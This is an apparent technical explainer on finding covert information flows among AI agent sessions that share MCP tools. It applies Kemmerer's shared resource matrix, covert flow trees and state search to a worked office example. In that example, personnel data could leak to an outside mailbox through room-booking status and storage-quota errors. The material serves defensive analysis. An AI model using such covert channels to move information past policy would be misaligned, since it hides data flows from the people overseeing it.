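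MCP-BiFlow would probably still miss the quota, even with the five lines of code above, because it follows data as the program copies it from one variable to another. The text "storage full" is a fixed string, with nothing copied from `used`. When MCP-BiFlow works backward from a tool's output, it deliberately ignores fixed strings and status messages that the server wrote itself. This is sensible when looking for untrusted text that could enter a model's context, but it misses implicit flows such as this one. Kemmerer's rule about conditions would catch this flow.

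VIPER-MCP, by Sun and colleagues, combines code analysis with test runs. It finds a suspicious path in the code, then repeatedly adjusts a request until an agent triggers the dangerous operation. This removes many false alarms, but VIPER-MCP too looks for dangerous operations such as shell commands, and it does not count a full quota as one.

### Running the tool

Calling a tool is the most direct way to find out what it does. To look for an M, the analyst records the shared attributes, makes the call and checks whether any changed. To look for an R, the analyst changes one attribute, repeats the same call and compares the results. A difference that appears reliably is strong evidence for the entry, even if it wasn't apparent from the tool's description or code.

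Comparisons like this need a controlled system. Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol has allowed any copy of a server to answer any request, so that a company can spread the load over several machines. Two calls in a test may therefore reach machines with different caches. An analyst who compares response times could mistake the effect of the caches for an effect of the attribute, or miss a real effect.

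Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, automated one kind of test run in a system called SandScope. It works as follows:

1. It places unique strings in files, environment variables (settings that a program inherits from the system) and the arguments of calls. Each string identifies where it came from.
2. It starts the server and calls some of its tools. Some programs can run in a sandbox, which limits what they can access. Others run normally and need separate protection.
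3. It collects the parts of the output that a model would probably see.
4. It searches this text for the unique strings, including partial copies and copies in a few simple encodings.

If a string from an environment variable appears in a tool's result, the tool must have read that variable. The analyst can then mark an R for the variable and an M for the caller's context. A string from the arguments shows only that the tool repeated what the caller gave it.

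On 30 test programs with known behaviour, SandScope correctly reported 16 of 18 problems and raised no false alarms on the 12 harmless programs. The two programs it missed imitated malware that contacts an attacker's server, but their output lacked the expected signs of this.

Real servers were much harder to run. Of 100 popular repositories, Tan and colleagues identified 91 that they could try to start and completed a basic scan of 35. Most of the others failed to build or start. They then ran a more thorough test on the 35 servers. It worked on 33, and planted strings appeared in the output of 12.

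Error messages can be useful evidence. In one case, SandScope gave a code-repository tool an invented identifier. The operation failed, but the error message repeated the identifier. This isn't necessarily a vulnerability, because the caller already knew the identifier. But an analyst who tests only successful calls will miss such flows.

Running a tool can also show that its description is incomplete. The description of one desktop configuration tool did not suggest network access, but SandScope recorded attempts to connect to an outside host. Of the 33 servers, 4 showed network activity that the researchers did not expect from the descriptions. Another 14 had tools that appeared capable of network access but didn't use it during the test. The analyst should keep the entries for these tools, since a different argument or a valid password might have triggered a connection.

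For the same reason, a SandScope report is positive evidence only. A planted string in the output proves that information flowed from the source to the output in that run. But there are several reasons why a string might not appear even though the tool does reveal something:

- The test didn't use the right arguments, or the tool needed a login or several earlier steps.
- SandScope avoided the tool because its name or description suggested that it would write, delete or change something.
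- The tool encrypted, compressed or summarised the data, so the string was no longer recognisable.
- The output depended on the data without containing any of it.

The last point applies to `upload_attachment`. Even if SandScope called the tool while the storage was full, the message "storage full" would contain none of the planted strings. SandScope would report no flow, although anyone who reads the message learns something about Q.

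### Filling in the office tools

Kemmerer's method lets the analyst combine different kinds of evidence in one table, such as code for some tools and English descriptions for others. One good piece of evidence from any source is enough to add an entry. Leaving a cell empty takes more care, because a short description or an uneventful test run doesn't prove that the tool never reads or changes the resource. The analyst should also note where each entry came from, so that they can recheck it when the tool changes.

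Here are the filled-in entries for the office. As before, P is the personnel file, H is Personnel's context, S is the status of the room slot, Q is the amount of storage used, C is Support's context and X is the outside mailbox.

| Tool | R | M |
|---|---|---|
| `read_personnel` | P, H | H |
| `book_room` | H, S | S, H |
| `save_note` | H, Q | Q, H |
| `check_room` | C, S | C |
| `upload_attachment` | C, Q | Q, C |
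| `send_email` | C | X |

The entries for `read_personnel` follow from its description. Personnel's context determines which employee the model looks up, and the tool reads that employee's record and adds the answer to the context. Similarly, `check_room` takes a question from Support's context and returns the slot's status. It doesn't change the slot, so it has no M for S.

The purpose of `book_room`, "Book the room slot", clearly implies an M for S. The tool also gets an R for S because it refuses the booking if the slot is already taken, and Personnel learns from the refusal that somebody else has the room.

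The table assumes that `send_email` always returns the same short confirmation. Support learns nothing new from it, so the tool gets no M for C. If the tool returned an error when the recipient's mailbox was full, it would also need an R for X and an M for C.

The two tools that save files need an entry for Q that their descriptions don't provide. To check `upload_attachment`, the analyst sets up a test copy of the storage with plenty of free space and uploads a small file. The upload succeeds and storage use rises, which gives an M for Q. The analyst then fills the storage to its limit and tries to upload the same file again, and the tool returns "storage full". Only Q has changed between the two calls, so the different result gives an R for Q. The message goes back to the model, which also gives an M for C. The same test on `save_note` gives the corresponding entries for Personnel.

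A vaguer error message would not remove the R. If the tool returned only "upload failed", Support could still tell a failed upload from a successful one. Even if the tool returned "done" in both cases, Q would still determine whether the file was saved, and Support might find out later when it tried to open the attachment.

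## Computing indirect flows with a shared resource matrix

The entries for each tool describe what can happen in one call. A personnel record can affect an email to a customer only through several calls, each changing something the next one depends on. Kemmerer's shared resource matrix methodology finds such chains by repeating a simple calculation.

Here are the office entries as a matrix, with a column for each tool:

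| Attribute | `read_personnel` | `book_room` | `save_note` | `check_room` | `upload_attachment` | `send_email` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (personnel file) | R | | | | | |
| H (Personnel's context) | R, M | R, M | R, M | | | |
| S (room slot) | | R, M | | R | | |
| Q (storage used) | | | R, M | | R, M | |
| C (Support's context) | | | | R, M | R, M | R |
| X (outside mailbox) | | | | | | M |

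Rows S and Q are already suspicious. In each, a Personnel tool has an M and a Support tool has an R, so Support may be able to notice what Personnel changed.

### The conditions for a channel

An R and an M in the same row don't prove that a channel exists. Kemmerer's four minimum conditions for a storage channel have counterparts for a timing channel:

| | Storage channel | Timing channel |
|---|---|---|
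| Access | Both sides have access to the same attribute | Both sides have access to the same attribute |
| Sender | Can make the attribute change | Can vary how long the receiver takes to detect a change in the attribute |
| Receiver | Can detect the change | Has a time reference such as a clock, as the sender must too |
| Coordination | Something starts the exchange and keeps its steps in order | Something starts the exchange and keeps its steps in order |

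For storage channels, the analyst can check the first three conditions against the matrix and drop any row that fails any of them. The fourth condition takes what Kemmerer called "imagination and insight", because the analyst has to invent a way for the two sides to coordinate, which could be a second, slower channel.

The sources disagree about whether the matrix works for timing channels. The University of Texas at Austin slides state that it doesn't. The National Computer Security Center considered it applicable in principle but of no specific help in finding timing channels.

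Kemmerer's own example supports the Center's view. In the sample system, processes take turns on one processor, and Kemmerer added an operation that lets a process give up its turn early. This puts an M in the row that records which process is running. The row is useless for a storage channel, since a process that checks it learns only that it is itself running. But a process with a clock can measure how long it waited for its turn, and another process can control that delay. Kemmerer could find the row from the matrix, but still had to work out that a process could use a clock to receive information this way.

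A receiver may not even need a clock. UC Davis' *Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026), a set of lecture slides, counts the order of events as a time reference. In its example, two virtual machines share a disk whose arm sweeps across numbered positions:

1. The receiver reads position 150.
2. The sender reads either position 140 or position 162.
3. The receiver requests positions 139 and 161 together.

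If the sender chose 140, the arm is already moving down and reaches 139 first. If the sender chose 162, the arm reaches 161 first, so the order of the two results carries one bit.

An agent that can make several calls at once could use the same trick. Suppose Support requests two documents from a shared search tool. If Personnel has just looked up one of them, a cache may return it first. An analyst should therefore give the cache a row even if no tool result contains a time.

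### The closure rule

Kemmerer illustrates indirect flows with a login command that reads the password file and updates a list of active users. Another command reads this list but never opens the password file. The second command should still get an R for the password file, because the login command may have changed the list in a way that reveals something about a password. The analyst can then check whether the list reveals anything.

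The general rule is to look at each R in a tool's column and find every tool that can change that attribute. Whatever those tools reference, the first tool references indirectly. The analyst adds these references to its column and repeats the process until there is nothing left to add. The result is the transitive closure of the matrix. (Kemmerer noted that this isn't the standard mathematical transitive closure, because each step uses both an R and an M.)

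In pseudocode, `original` and `closed` hold the R entries. The M entries never change.

```
closed = copy of original
repeat:
    before = copy of closed
    for each tool t:
        for each attribute a that t references in before:
            for each tool u that modifies a:
                add u's references in original
                    to t's references in closed
until closed equals before
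```

The procedure must end because it only adds entries and the matrix has a finite number of cells. It needs at most A passes, where A is the number of attributes. Each added R comes from a chain of attributes, and the shortest such chain never repeats an attribute, so it has at most A − 1 steps. One more pass confirms that there is nothing left to add.

With T tools, a pass of this simple version takes at most about T²A² steps. A faster program would first combine, for each attribute, the references of all tools that modify it. It would then look up each attribute only once per column, for a total of about 2TA² steps. For 200 tools and 100 attributes, that is 4 million steps, which take a laptop well under a second, far less time than filling in the matrix. By 1981, Kemmerer had written a Pascal program to compute the closure.

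### The office example

Here is how the column for `send_email` grows:

| Pass | New R | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C | The model writes the email from Support's context |
| 1 | S, Q | `check_room` and `upload_attachment` modify C and reference S and Q |
| 2 | H | `book_room` modifies S, `save_note` modifies Q, and both reference H |
| 3 | P | `read_personnel` modifies H and references P |
| 4 | None | No tool modifies P |

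Each pass uses the original columns of the modifying tools, so the pass number shows how many steps an attribute is from Support's context. If the program used the updated columns instead, it would reach the same final matrix, possibly in fewer passes, but the pass number would no longer show this distance.

The other columns grow in the same way. In the closed matrix below, a lowercase r marks an indirect reference:

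| Attribute | `read_personnel` | `book_room` | `save_note` | `check_room` | `upload_attachment` | `send_email` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | R | r | r | r | r | r |
| H | R, M | R, M | R, M | r | r | r |
| S | r | R, M | r | R | r | r |
| Q | r | r | R, M | r | R, M | r |
| C | r | r | r | R, M | R, M | R |
| X | | | | | | M |

The closure added 19 references to the original 11. The policy forbids any flow from P or H to C or X, so the analyst looks for tools that modify C or X and reference P or H. Three tools modify C or X (`check_room`, `upload_attachment` and `send_email`), and all three now reference both P and H.

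The reasons in the pass table also show how the information could travel from the personnel file to the outside mailbox:

- **Through the booking:** P → `read_personnel` → H → `book_room` → S → `check_room` → C → `send_email` → X
- **Through the quota:** P → `read_personnel` → H → `save_note` → Q → `upload_attachment` → C → `send_email` → X

Either route could produce an innocent-looking email. On the first, Support might tell a customer that the small meeting room is taken on Friday. On the second, it might apologise that it couldn't save an attachment because the storage was full.

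Both routes produce the same r in the `send_email` column. If the company gave each session its own quota, that r would remain because the booking route would still exist. A program that computes the closure should therefore record every reason for an entry, not only the first it finds.

The closure isn't always necessary. The National Computer Security Center advised that an analyst who treats the operating system as a black box can skip it, since it would add nothing about flows inside the system and would show only how programs outside could use information they had obtained covertly. But with agents, that use can matter a great deal. The original matrix suggested that Personnel could signal to Support, and the closure also showed that the signal could carry information from a personnel file to a customer's mailbox.

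### Sorting the potential channels

Kemmerer sorted each reference to an attribute that another process might have changed into one of four categories. The sample system, in which processes lock, open, read and write files, provides an example of each:

- **A permitted flow already exists.** The sender can write to a file, and the receiver can read it. They have no need to signal through the file's lock, because the sender can put the message in the file.
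- **Nothing useful gets through.** Locking a file depends on whether someone has unlocked it, and only the process that locked a file can unlock it. The closure therefore adds an indirect reference to who held the lock. But the caller could learn only that the same process had locked and unlocked the file, which is always true.
- **The sender and receiver are the same.** This is the earlier case of a process that finds out only that it holds a lock itself.
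- **A potential channel exists.** One process may read a file, and another may write to it but not read it. The first opens the file to send a 1 or leaves it closed to send a 0. The second tries to lock the file, which works only if nobody is reading it, and then checks whether the lock took effect.

Kemmerer's summary covers 28 combinations of an attribute and an operation. Six fall into the first category, nine each into the second and third, and four into the last. These four involve only two attributes: whether a file is locked and which processes have it open.

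In the office, the direct references to the two shared attributes sort as follows:

| Attribute | Changed by | Noticed by | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | `book_room` | `check_room` | Potential channel |
| S | `book_room` | `book_room` | Same party |
| Q | `save_note` | `upload_attachment` | Potential channel |
| Q | `upload_attachment` | `save_note` | Permitted flow |
| Q | `save_note` | `save_note` | Same party |
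| Q | `upload_attachment` | `upload_attachment` | Same party |

The fourth row is permitted because the policy allows any flow from Support to Personnel. A narrower permission might not cover every flow. For example, if the policy let Personnel send Support only the dates of staff holidays, a signal about a dismissal would still break it.

The analyst doesn't have to sort each of the 19 indirect references here, because any forbidden flow has to leave Personnel and only the two potential channels in the table allow that. But this shortcut depends on the policy. Suppose the policy allowed Personnel to write to a manager's session and the manager's session to write to Support, but prohibited personnel data from reaching Support. Each step would be permitted, and the analyst would need the closure to notice that together they break the rule.

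A potential channel is real only if someone could use it. The booking channel needs a slot that Personnel can book and Support can check. If somebody else has already taken the slot, Personnel's booking fails and sends no signal. The quota channel works only when the storage is almost full, but Support could arrange that by uploading its own files. Both channels therefore look usable, but the analyst still has to find a sequence of calls that works.

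### Experience with the method

Kemmerer and several colleagues first applied the method to the design of a secure network front end, a system that handles another computer's network traffic. They found storage and timing channels, which could typically carry 20 bits per second. The designers then changed the system to block or slow these channels. The design was proprietary, so Kemmerer used the small file system to explain the method.

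Kemmerer also found that the matrix could reveal attributes designers had forgotten and showed which operations a change would affect. People who weren't involved in the security analysis could check it easily. Millen recalls that people preferred the method to the automated flow analysers of the time, which required formal specifications that programmers disliked writing. An analyst could fill in a matrix from a summary of the system's commands, though Millen did not recommend this.

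UC Davis describes how analysts also applied the method to the Secure Ada Target, a computer system designed to keep information at different secrecy levels separate. They built the matrix by hand from an earlier flow analysis, computed its closure, and found two covert channels, one through an object's secrecy level and one through its type.

But the closure cannot make up for a missing entry. The National Computer Security Center compared two matrices for three internal variables of Secure Xenix, one that an analyst filled in from the reference manuals and one from an automated analysis of the source code. The matrix from the manuals missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. In the office, if the analyst overlooked the R for Q in `upload_attachment`, the quota route would be missing from the results, with no sign of the gap.

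The Center pointed out that the method can't prove an operation secure in isolation, because the danger may lie in how it combines with others. A company that adds a tool therefore has to recompute the closure, even if the tool looks harmless and the existing tools haven't changed.

### Why the closure produces false alarms

According to the University of Texas at Austin slides, an R or M means that the operation references or modifies an attribute "under some circumstances". The matrix doesn't record those circumstances, so the closure may join an R that holds in one situation to an M that holds only in another.

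In a Unix example from the National Computer Security Center, the operations for reading and writing a file call the same internal function in different modes. Some flows in that function occur only in write mode, but an analysis of the function may list them as potential channels for the read operation, which can never use them.

The state of the system can have a similar effect. In Unix, `creat` makes a new file if none has the given name, which reduces the number of free file entries. If the file already exists, `creat` empties it instead, which can increase the number of free disk blocks. A single call can't do both, but the `creat` column has an M for both numbers.

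A scheduled program in the office could produce the same kind of false alarm. Suppose it has two modes:

- In public mode, it reads the staff phone list and writes to a folder that everyone can see.
- In private mode, it reads the personnel file and writes to a folder that only Personnel can see.

If both modes share a column, the closure will include a flow from the personnel file to the public folder. The analyst can prevent this by giving each mode its own column, provided that a fixed timetable sets the mode.

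Separate columns do not remove the flow if an agent chooses the mode. Personnel might run the program in public mode because it has read about a dismissal. The update to the public folder would then reveal something about the personnel file, even though the program copied only phone numbers. Both columns therefore need an R for Personnel's context, and with those entries the closure includes the flow again. This alarm is justified because the choice of mode is an implicit flow.

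Other false alarms occur when a row is too broad. In Secure Xenix, a process could signal by filling a shared table of open files. The operation `fork`, which starts a new process, also changes this table, but it only updates the count of processes using an existing entry. It can't fill the table, so it can't send this signal. If the analyst gave that count a separate row, `fork` would no longer appear to modify the table itself.

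False alarms can far outnumber real channels. The Center's guide describes an automated flow analysis of SCOMP, a secure system built by Honeywell. The analysis left 68 possible violations, 14 of which led to covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about 20 lines, and all but one were false.

Both tools used a different method, which gives every variable a secrecy level. The matrix doesn't need these levels, so it avoids a major source of false alarms. But the Center warned that the matrix can also report flows that the other method would rule out automatically. These figures therefore don't provide an error rate for the matrix, but they suggest that analysts should set aside time to check its results.

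Noting the conditions beside each entry helps the analyst check whether all of a chain's conditions could occur in the right order when the closure finds one. For example, storage must be nearly full when Personnel saves its note, and it must still be full when Support tries to upload a file.

### How contexts make everything reachable

Every cell in the closed office matrix has an R, except in row X. Each tool therefore appears to depend on almost everything. This makes the matrix less useful, because it no longer distinguishes tools closely connected to the personnel file from those only remotely connected to it.

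This is largely because every tool references its session's context and nearly every tool modifies it. An ordinary program might store an operation's result in a variable that it uses only once, so the closure would add far fewer references.

The effect is strongest when one session has all the tools. Suppose the company replaced Personnel and Support with a single session that had one context, K. All six tools would reference K, and all except `send_email` would modify it. On the first pass, every column would gain the references of those five tools. All the columns would then contain the same four references, to P, K, S and Q, and the next pass would add nothing.

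The analyst can't dismiss these alarms, unlike the one about the read and write modes, because the model really could let a personnel record influence any later call. But the matrix doesn't show how likely this is or which calls would reveal the most.

If the sessions have separate contexts, the company could remove the personnel file from the `send_email` column by giving each session its own quota and stopping Support from checking the room. The column would then reference only Support's context and quota. With a single context, the same changes would leave the file in the column, because `read_personnel` would still put the record into the context from which the model writes the email.

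The company could also split Personnel into two sessions, one that reads personnel files and one that only books rooms. If the booking session never received anything from the first, `book_room` would no longer reference the personnel file, and only the quota route would remain.

But a dismissal meeting still needs a room, so somebody has to send the booking session a request. A manager could send a form that contains only a date and the number of seats. The booking would still reveal that a meeting was planned, but the manager would decide what to pass on, and the analyst would have one form to check instead of everything in the first session's context.

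Starting each task with an empty context helps in a similar way when a session handles many tasks. The analyst can then give each context its own row and each session its own copy of the tool columns. Fifty sessions with six tools each would need 50 rows for contexts and 300 columns, which is still a small calculation. Any memory that carries over between tasks also needs a row, because it could reconnect the contexts.

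A single poorly specified tool can undo much of this separation. The worst-case rule gives a tool with an undefined result an R in every row. If that result enters Support's context, the closure gives every Support tool a reference to the personnel file, even if the poorly specified tool has never had access to it. The analyst should therefore examine such tools before rearranging the sessions.

### Agents that run at the same time

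Kemmerer assumed that only one process was active at a time and that each operation finished before the next one began. This avoided what Kemmerer called the "combinatoric disaster" of concurrency. The steps of two calls can interleave in 20 orders if each call has three steps, and in 184,756 orders if each has ten.

Agents often run at the same time, and one agent may have several calls in progress. Computing the closure takes no longer in this case, because the matrix doesn't list the possible orders of calls. But its entries may be incomplete if the analyst considered only one call at a time.

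Suppose the two office tools that save files use the code from the previous section. Each checks the recorded total, writes the file and then updates the total. The disk holds 100 gigabytes, which is also the limit, and 98 are in use. Personnel and Support each save a one-gigabyte file at the same moment:

1. Both tools read the recorded total as 98.
2. Both write their files, so the disk is now full.
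3. Both set the recorded total to 99.

If Support then uploads another one-gigabyte file, the tool's check passes because 99 plus 1 doesn't exceed the limit. But the disk has no space left, so the write fails with an operating system error instead of the usual "storage full". Support can tell from the different error that another save overlapped with its own.

The original matrix would not reveal this, because it combines the recorded total and the space actually used in a single attribute, Q. These two need separate rows, and each tool needs separate columns for its check, write and update.

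Programmers normally prevent the error with a lock that makes one save wait for the other. The lock then needs its own row in the matrix, because a session that has to wait can detect that another session is saving a file.

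## Searching sequences of calls and changes of permission

The closed matrix shows that a personnel record could affect an email, but it omits the order of calls and the conditions for each one. If Support checks the room before Personnel books it, Support learns nothing about the booking. The matrix also covers only fixed permissions, although some tools let one session give another access during a run.

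Order matters most when the individual calls reveal little. UC Davis describes a channel in the Secure Ada Target in which a high-secrecy program creates an object to send a 1 and does nothing to send a 0. The low-secrecy receiver then takes four steps:

1. It tries to create the same object at its own level. The system doesn't report whether this worked.
2. It tries to give another type of program permission to read and write the object, again without a report.
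3. It writes a 1 to the object.
4. It reads the object.

If the read returns 1, the receiver's own object exists, so the sender created nothing. If the read returns nothing, the sender's object was already there. An analyst who tested only the create operation would see no difference between the two cases.

### Covert flow trees

*Covert Flow Trees* (Porras and Kemmerer, 1991) introduced a way to find such sequences. The analyst draws a tree for one attribute, with the goal "information passes through this attribute" at the root. The goal requires someone to change the attribute and someone else to recognise the change. The analyst makes each requirement a branch and divides it further until every path ends in an operation or in a failure symbol, which means that no operation can complete the path.

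The branch for changing the attribute simply lists every operation that modifies it. The branch for recognising the change splits in two:

- **Directly:** an operation returns the attribute's value.
- **By inference:** an operation references the attribute and modifies another one, and the receiver recognises the change in that other attribute. The analyst then has to draw a recognition branch for it too.

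A path can loop back to an attribute it has already passed, so the analyst limits how many times the tree may follow a loop.

UC Davis applies the method to the lock on a file, which `Lockfile` and `Unlockfile` change. The receiver can recognise the change directly with `Filelocked`, which returns the state of the lock. It can also do so indirectly by calling `Openfile`, which adds the caller to the file's list of users if the file is unlocked but returns no value, and then `Fileopened`, which shows whether the list is empty. Two ways to change the lock and two ways to recognise the change give four sequences. The journal version, *Covert flow trees* (Kemmerer and Porras, 1991), describes the result as a comprehensive list of the sequences that support communication through an attribute.

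Here is a tree for S, the status of the room slot. It leaves out branches in which Personnel detects its own booking and branches that run through the quota.

```
Information passes through S
  AND
  |-- Someone changes S
  |     book_room
  |-- Someone recognises the change in S
        OR
        |-- Directly
        |     check_room
        |-- By inference, through C (Support's context)
              AND
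              |-- check_room
              |-- Someone recognises the change in C
                    By inference, through X (outside mailbox)
                      AND
                      |-- send_email
                      |-- Someone recognises the change in X
                            open_mailbox
```

None of the six office tools returns the contents of the outside mailbox, so a tree built from them alone would end there in a failure symbol. But the customer can open the mailbox, so the analyst has to add an operation for this, and for what any other observer outside the system can do.

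The tree gives one way to change S, `book_room`, and two ways to recognise the change. Support can call `check_room`, or Support can call `check_room` and `send_email`, and the customer can then open the mailbox. Neither sequence includes the step that gives Personnel the secret. To find it, the analyst traces back from `book_room`, which references Personnel's context, to `read_personnel`, which puts the record there. The full sequence is then `read_personnel`, `book_room`, `check_room`, `send_email`.

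Like the matrix, the tree doesn't record preconditions, so the analyst still has to check that the sequence can work.

### A channel that opens during the run

Suppose the company closes the booking and quota channels by giving each session its own quota and withdrawing Support's permission to use `check_room`. Support's calls to it now return the same refusal whether the slot is free or taken.

The company then adds a tool called `share_calendar`, with which Personnel can let another session check the room. Whether Support learns anything now depends on the order of calls:

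| Sequence | What Support learns about the slot |
|---|---|
| `read_personnel`, `book_room`, `check_room` | Nothing |
| `read_personnel`, `book_room`, `check_room`, `share_calendar` | Nothing yet |
| `read_personnel`, `book_room`, `share_calendar`, `check_room` | It is taken |
| `share_calendar`, `read_personnel`, `book_room`, `check_room` | It is taken |

An analyst who filled in the matrix from the initial permissions would leave out the R for S in the `check_room` column and miss this channel. Marking what a tool could do under any permission that someone might grant during the run fixes this omission. Support's permission also needs a row of its own, with an M for `share_calendar` and an R for `check_room`. The closure will then include the flow, though it won't show that Personnel has to share the calendar first.

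The new row reveals another channel. If Personnel shares the calendar only when a dismissal is coming, Support can learn of the dismissal by seeing that `check_room` works, even if nobody has booked the room.

### Searching states instead of sequences

A computer could try every sequence, but the number of sequences grows quickly with their length. Counting only the names of the tools, six tools give 1,296 sequences of four calls and 1,679,616 sequences of eight. If each tool accepted ten different arguments, there would be about 13 million sequences of four calls and 168 trillion of eight.

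Many sequences lead to the same situation, so searching through states is more efficient than searching through sequences. A state describes everything that affects what can happen next. The program starts from the initial state, tries each permitted call and records any state it has not seen before. It repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. The program does not need to predict which calls the language model will make, because it tries every permitted one.

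For the office with `share_calendar`, five yes-or-no facts are enough for a simple model:

- Personnel's context contains the secret.
- The room slot depends on the secret.
- Support may check the room.
- Support's context depends on the secret.
- The outside mailbox depends on the secret.

Each tool can make one fact true. For example, `check_room` makes Support's context depend on the secret if the slot already depends on it and Support has permission to check the slot. Only eight of the 32 combinations of the five facts can occur. From the initial state, the search finds two new states after one call, two more after two calls, and one more after each of the third, fourth and fifth calls. In the last state, the secret has affected the mailbox. A sixth call adds no new states, so the program has covered sequences of every length in this model. Although there are eight states, there are 16,807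 sequences of exactly five calls to the seven tools, and only three of them carry the secret to the mailbox.

### What a bounded search leaves out

Real systems often have too many states to explore fully. Bounded model checking examines only runs up to a chosen length. The analyst writes a logical formula that is true if some run of that length leads from the initial state to a forbidden one, and a program called a solver searches for values that make it true. Any values it finds give the sequence of calls. Doshi and colleagues used this kind of search for their calendar agent.

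If the solver finds nothing, runs longer than the search limit remain unchecked. In the model above, a limit of four calls would miss the flow to the mailbox. Quotas can require much longer runs. With 100 gigabytes of empty storage and one-gigabyte files, the message "storage full" can appear only after a hundred files fill the disk, so a search limited to eight calls would not reach it.

Abstraction can help by replacing detailed values with broader ones. For example, the model could record only whether the disk is full and allow any save to fill it. The search would then reach a full disk after one call. It would still cover every real run, but it would also consider impossible ones, such as a single small file filling an empty disk, and these may cause false alarms.

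An abstraction that leaves out an effect is more dangerous. The five-fact model does not include the possibility that Personnel's decision to share the calendar depends on the secret. If it does, four calls are enough to carry information about the secret to the mailbox: `read_personnel`, `share_calendar`, `check_room`, `send_email`. The program missed this sequence even though it searched every state in its model.

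Symmetry reduces the number of cases to search when parts of the system are interchangeable. Suppose there are ten identical Support sessions, each of which either has or hasn't received a signal. Tracking only how many have received it, rather than which ones, reduces the number of cases from 1,024 to 11. This works only if the sessions have the same permissions and the policy treats them alike.

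### Why no program can decide every case

The office search ends because the model has a fixed set of sessions and objects. If agents can keep creating files or starting other agents, the search may never end.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this problem with a table of permissions. It has a row for each subject, such as a process, a column for each object, and a set of rights in each cell. Commands change the table. A command may first check that certain rights are present. It then carries out a fixed series of operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. In this notation, `share_calendar` looks like this:

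```
command share_calendar(giver, receiver, calendar)
    if own in (giver, calendar)
    then enter read into (receiver, calendar)
```

The safety question is whether some sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that did not have it before. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for every set of commands and every starting table. In their proof, the table simulates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, and newly created subjects extend the machine's memory. The right appears in a new cell only if the machine reaches a particular state, and no algorithm can predict for all machines whether that will happen.

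The result does not rule out an answer for a particular system. Harrison and colleagues note that an algorithm might even exist for a whole class of systems, and they give one for a restricted class. The result also concerns only rights, and an agent can signal through the quota without gaining any new rights.

Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, noticed that "before" in the safety question could mean either just before a command or at the start of the run. Under the first reading, a system counts as unsafe if Personnel withdraws Support's access to the calendar and later restores it, even though Support had that access from the start. Tripunitara and Li proved that the question is also undecidable under the second reading, even for one particular right, subject and object. If the system is sufficiently general, then, no algorithm can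 always determine whether Support could ever gain access to Personnel's calendar.

Restrictions on the commands can make the question decidable:

| Restriction | Can an algorithm always decide? |
|---|---|
| Commands create no subjects or objects | Yes, because the table can take only finitely many forms |
| Each command performs only one operation | Yes, but the question of whether a right can leak is NP-complete |
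| Commands delete and destroy nothing, and each checks at most one right | Yes |
| Commands delete and destroy nothing, but may check two rights | No |

NP-complete means that a program can quickly check a proposed leak, but no known method quickly finds one in every case. Tripunitara and Li confirmed this result after finding a mistake in the original proof, which assumed that deletions could be ignored. The last two results come from later work by Harrison and Ruzzo.

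An agent platform with fixed sessions, tools and objects resembles the case without creation, even if users can switch permissions on and off. With two sessions, three objects and two possible rights, the permission table has 12 yes-or-no entries, so it can take at most 4,096 forms, and a program can search them all.

If approvals on a platform accumulate and nobody can withdraw them, the platform resembles the cases without deletion. Whether the question is decidable depends partly on how many existing rights each approval requires. The restriction to one operation per command rarely fits, because a tool that creates a file normally also makes the caller its owner. Harrison and colleagues called systems with this restriction "not terribly realistic".

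A platform where agents can start other agents, create objects and pass on permissions under several conditions resembles the general case. The company can make the search finite by limiting how many agents and objects may exist, but the result then holds only while the platform enforces those limits.

### The take-grant model

O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, contrasts the undecidability result with a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year. For that system, an algorithm can decide the security question in time proportional to the system's size. It became known as the take-grant model, and it has four rules for changing rights:

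- **Take:** if A has the right to take from B, A can acquire any right that B has over C.
- **Grant:** if A has the right to grant to B, A can give B any right that A has over C.
- **Create:** a subject can create something new and receive rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up rights over something.

Bishop and Snyder later added rules for information that reaches someone who has no right to read its source. In each rule in the table below, information moves from Z to X. Any party that reads or writes must be a subject, such as a session, because a file can't act.

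| Rule | When information can move from Z to X |
|---|---|
| Post | Z can write to Y, and X can read Y |
| Pass | Y can read Z and write to X |
| Spy | X can read Y, and Y can read Z |
| Find | Z can write to Y, and Y can write to X |

These rules can reproduce the booking route in the original office without giving any session a new right. Personnel can write to the calendar and Support can read it, so by the post rule information can pass from Personnel to Support. Personnel can also read the personnel file, so by the spy rule information can pass from the file to Support. Support can write to the outside mailbox, so by the pass rule the information can reach the mailbox.

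The quota route appears only if the analyst adds the quota as an object and counts saving a file as both reading and writing the quota. Ordinary permissions would not include those rights.

The take-grant model suits agents that hand access tokens to one another. A main agent uses the grant rule when it gives a helper its token, and it has the take right if it can use all of the helper's tokens. But real platforms often add conditions, such as approval by a manager, and the model's fast method may not apply when they do.

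### Tools that appear during a run

A search also needs a complete list of tools, but an agent may discover more tools while it works. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) describes this as one case of a wider problem with judging a changing system by what is visible at one moment.

Inspecting a network at a single step can miss a path that forms over several steps. In one small network, computers 0 and 1 are supposed to stay separate from computers 2 and 3. Links join 0 to 1 and 2 to 3 at even-numbered steps, and 0 to 2 and 1 to 3 at odd-numbered steps. An inspector who looks at an even step sees no link between the two groups, but a message can travel from 0 to 1 at that step and then to 3 at the next. In a version with 16,384 computers, 93% of the time no link connected the two halves, but a defender who did not know the schedule would still have to block 8,192 links permanently.

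Takashita recommends computing containment from every path that could exist. For a trading application, he built a checker that works out which functions each entry point can call, directly or through other functions. It reports an error if an entry point can reach a dangerous function that its permissions don't list. Takashita planted eight violations in a copy of the application, and the checker caught all of them. An existing test, which searched one file for forbidden names, caught two. It missed, for example, a call to the order function through a helper, and one of its forbidden names did not occur in the application.

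Takashita wrote the application, the checker and the violations, so the perfect score is weak evidence about other software. When he tried the checker on a note-taking program, it first found only 3 of the 11 entry points that could reach dangerous functions, because it did not recognise one kind of message between parts of the program and one way of naming modules. The checker also follows function calls but not changes to shared objects, so it would not find the quota channel.

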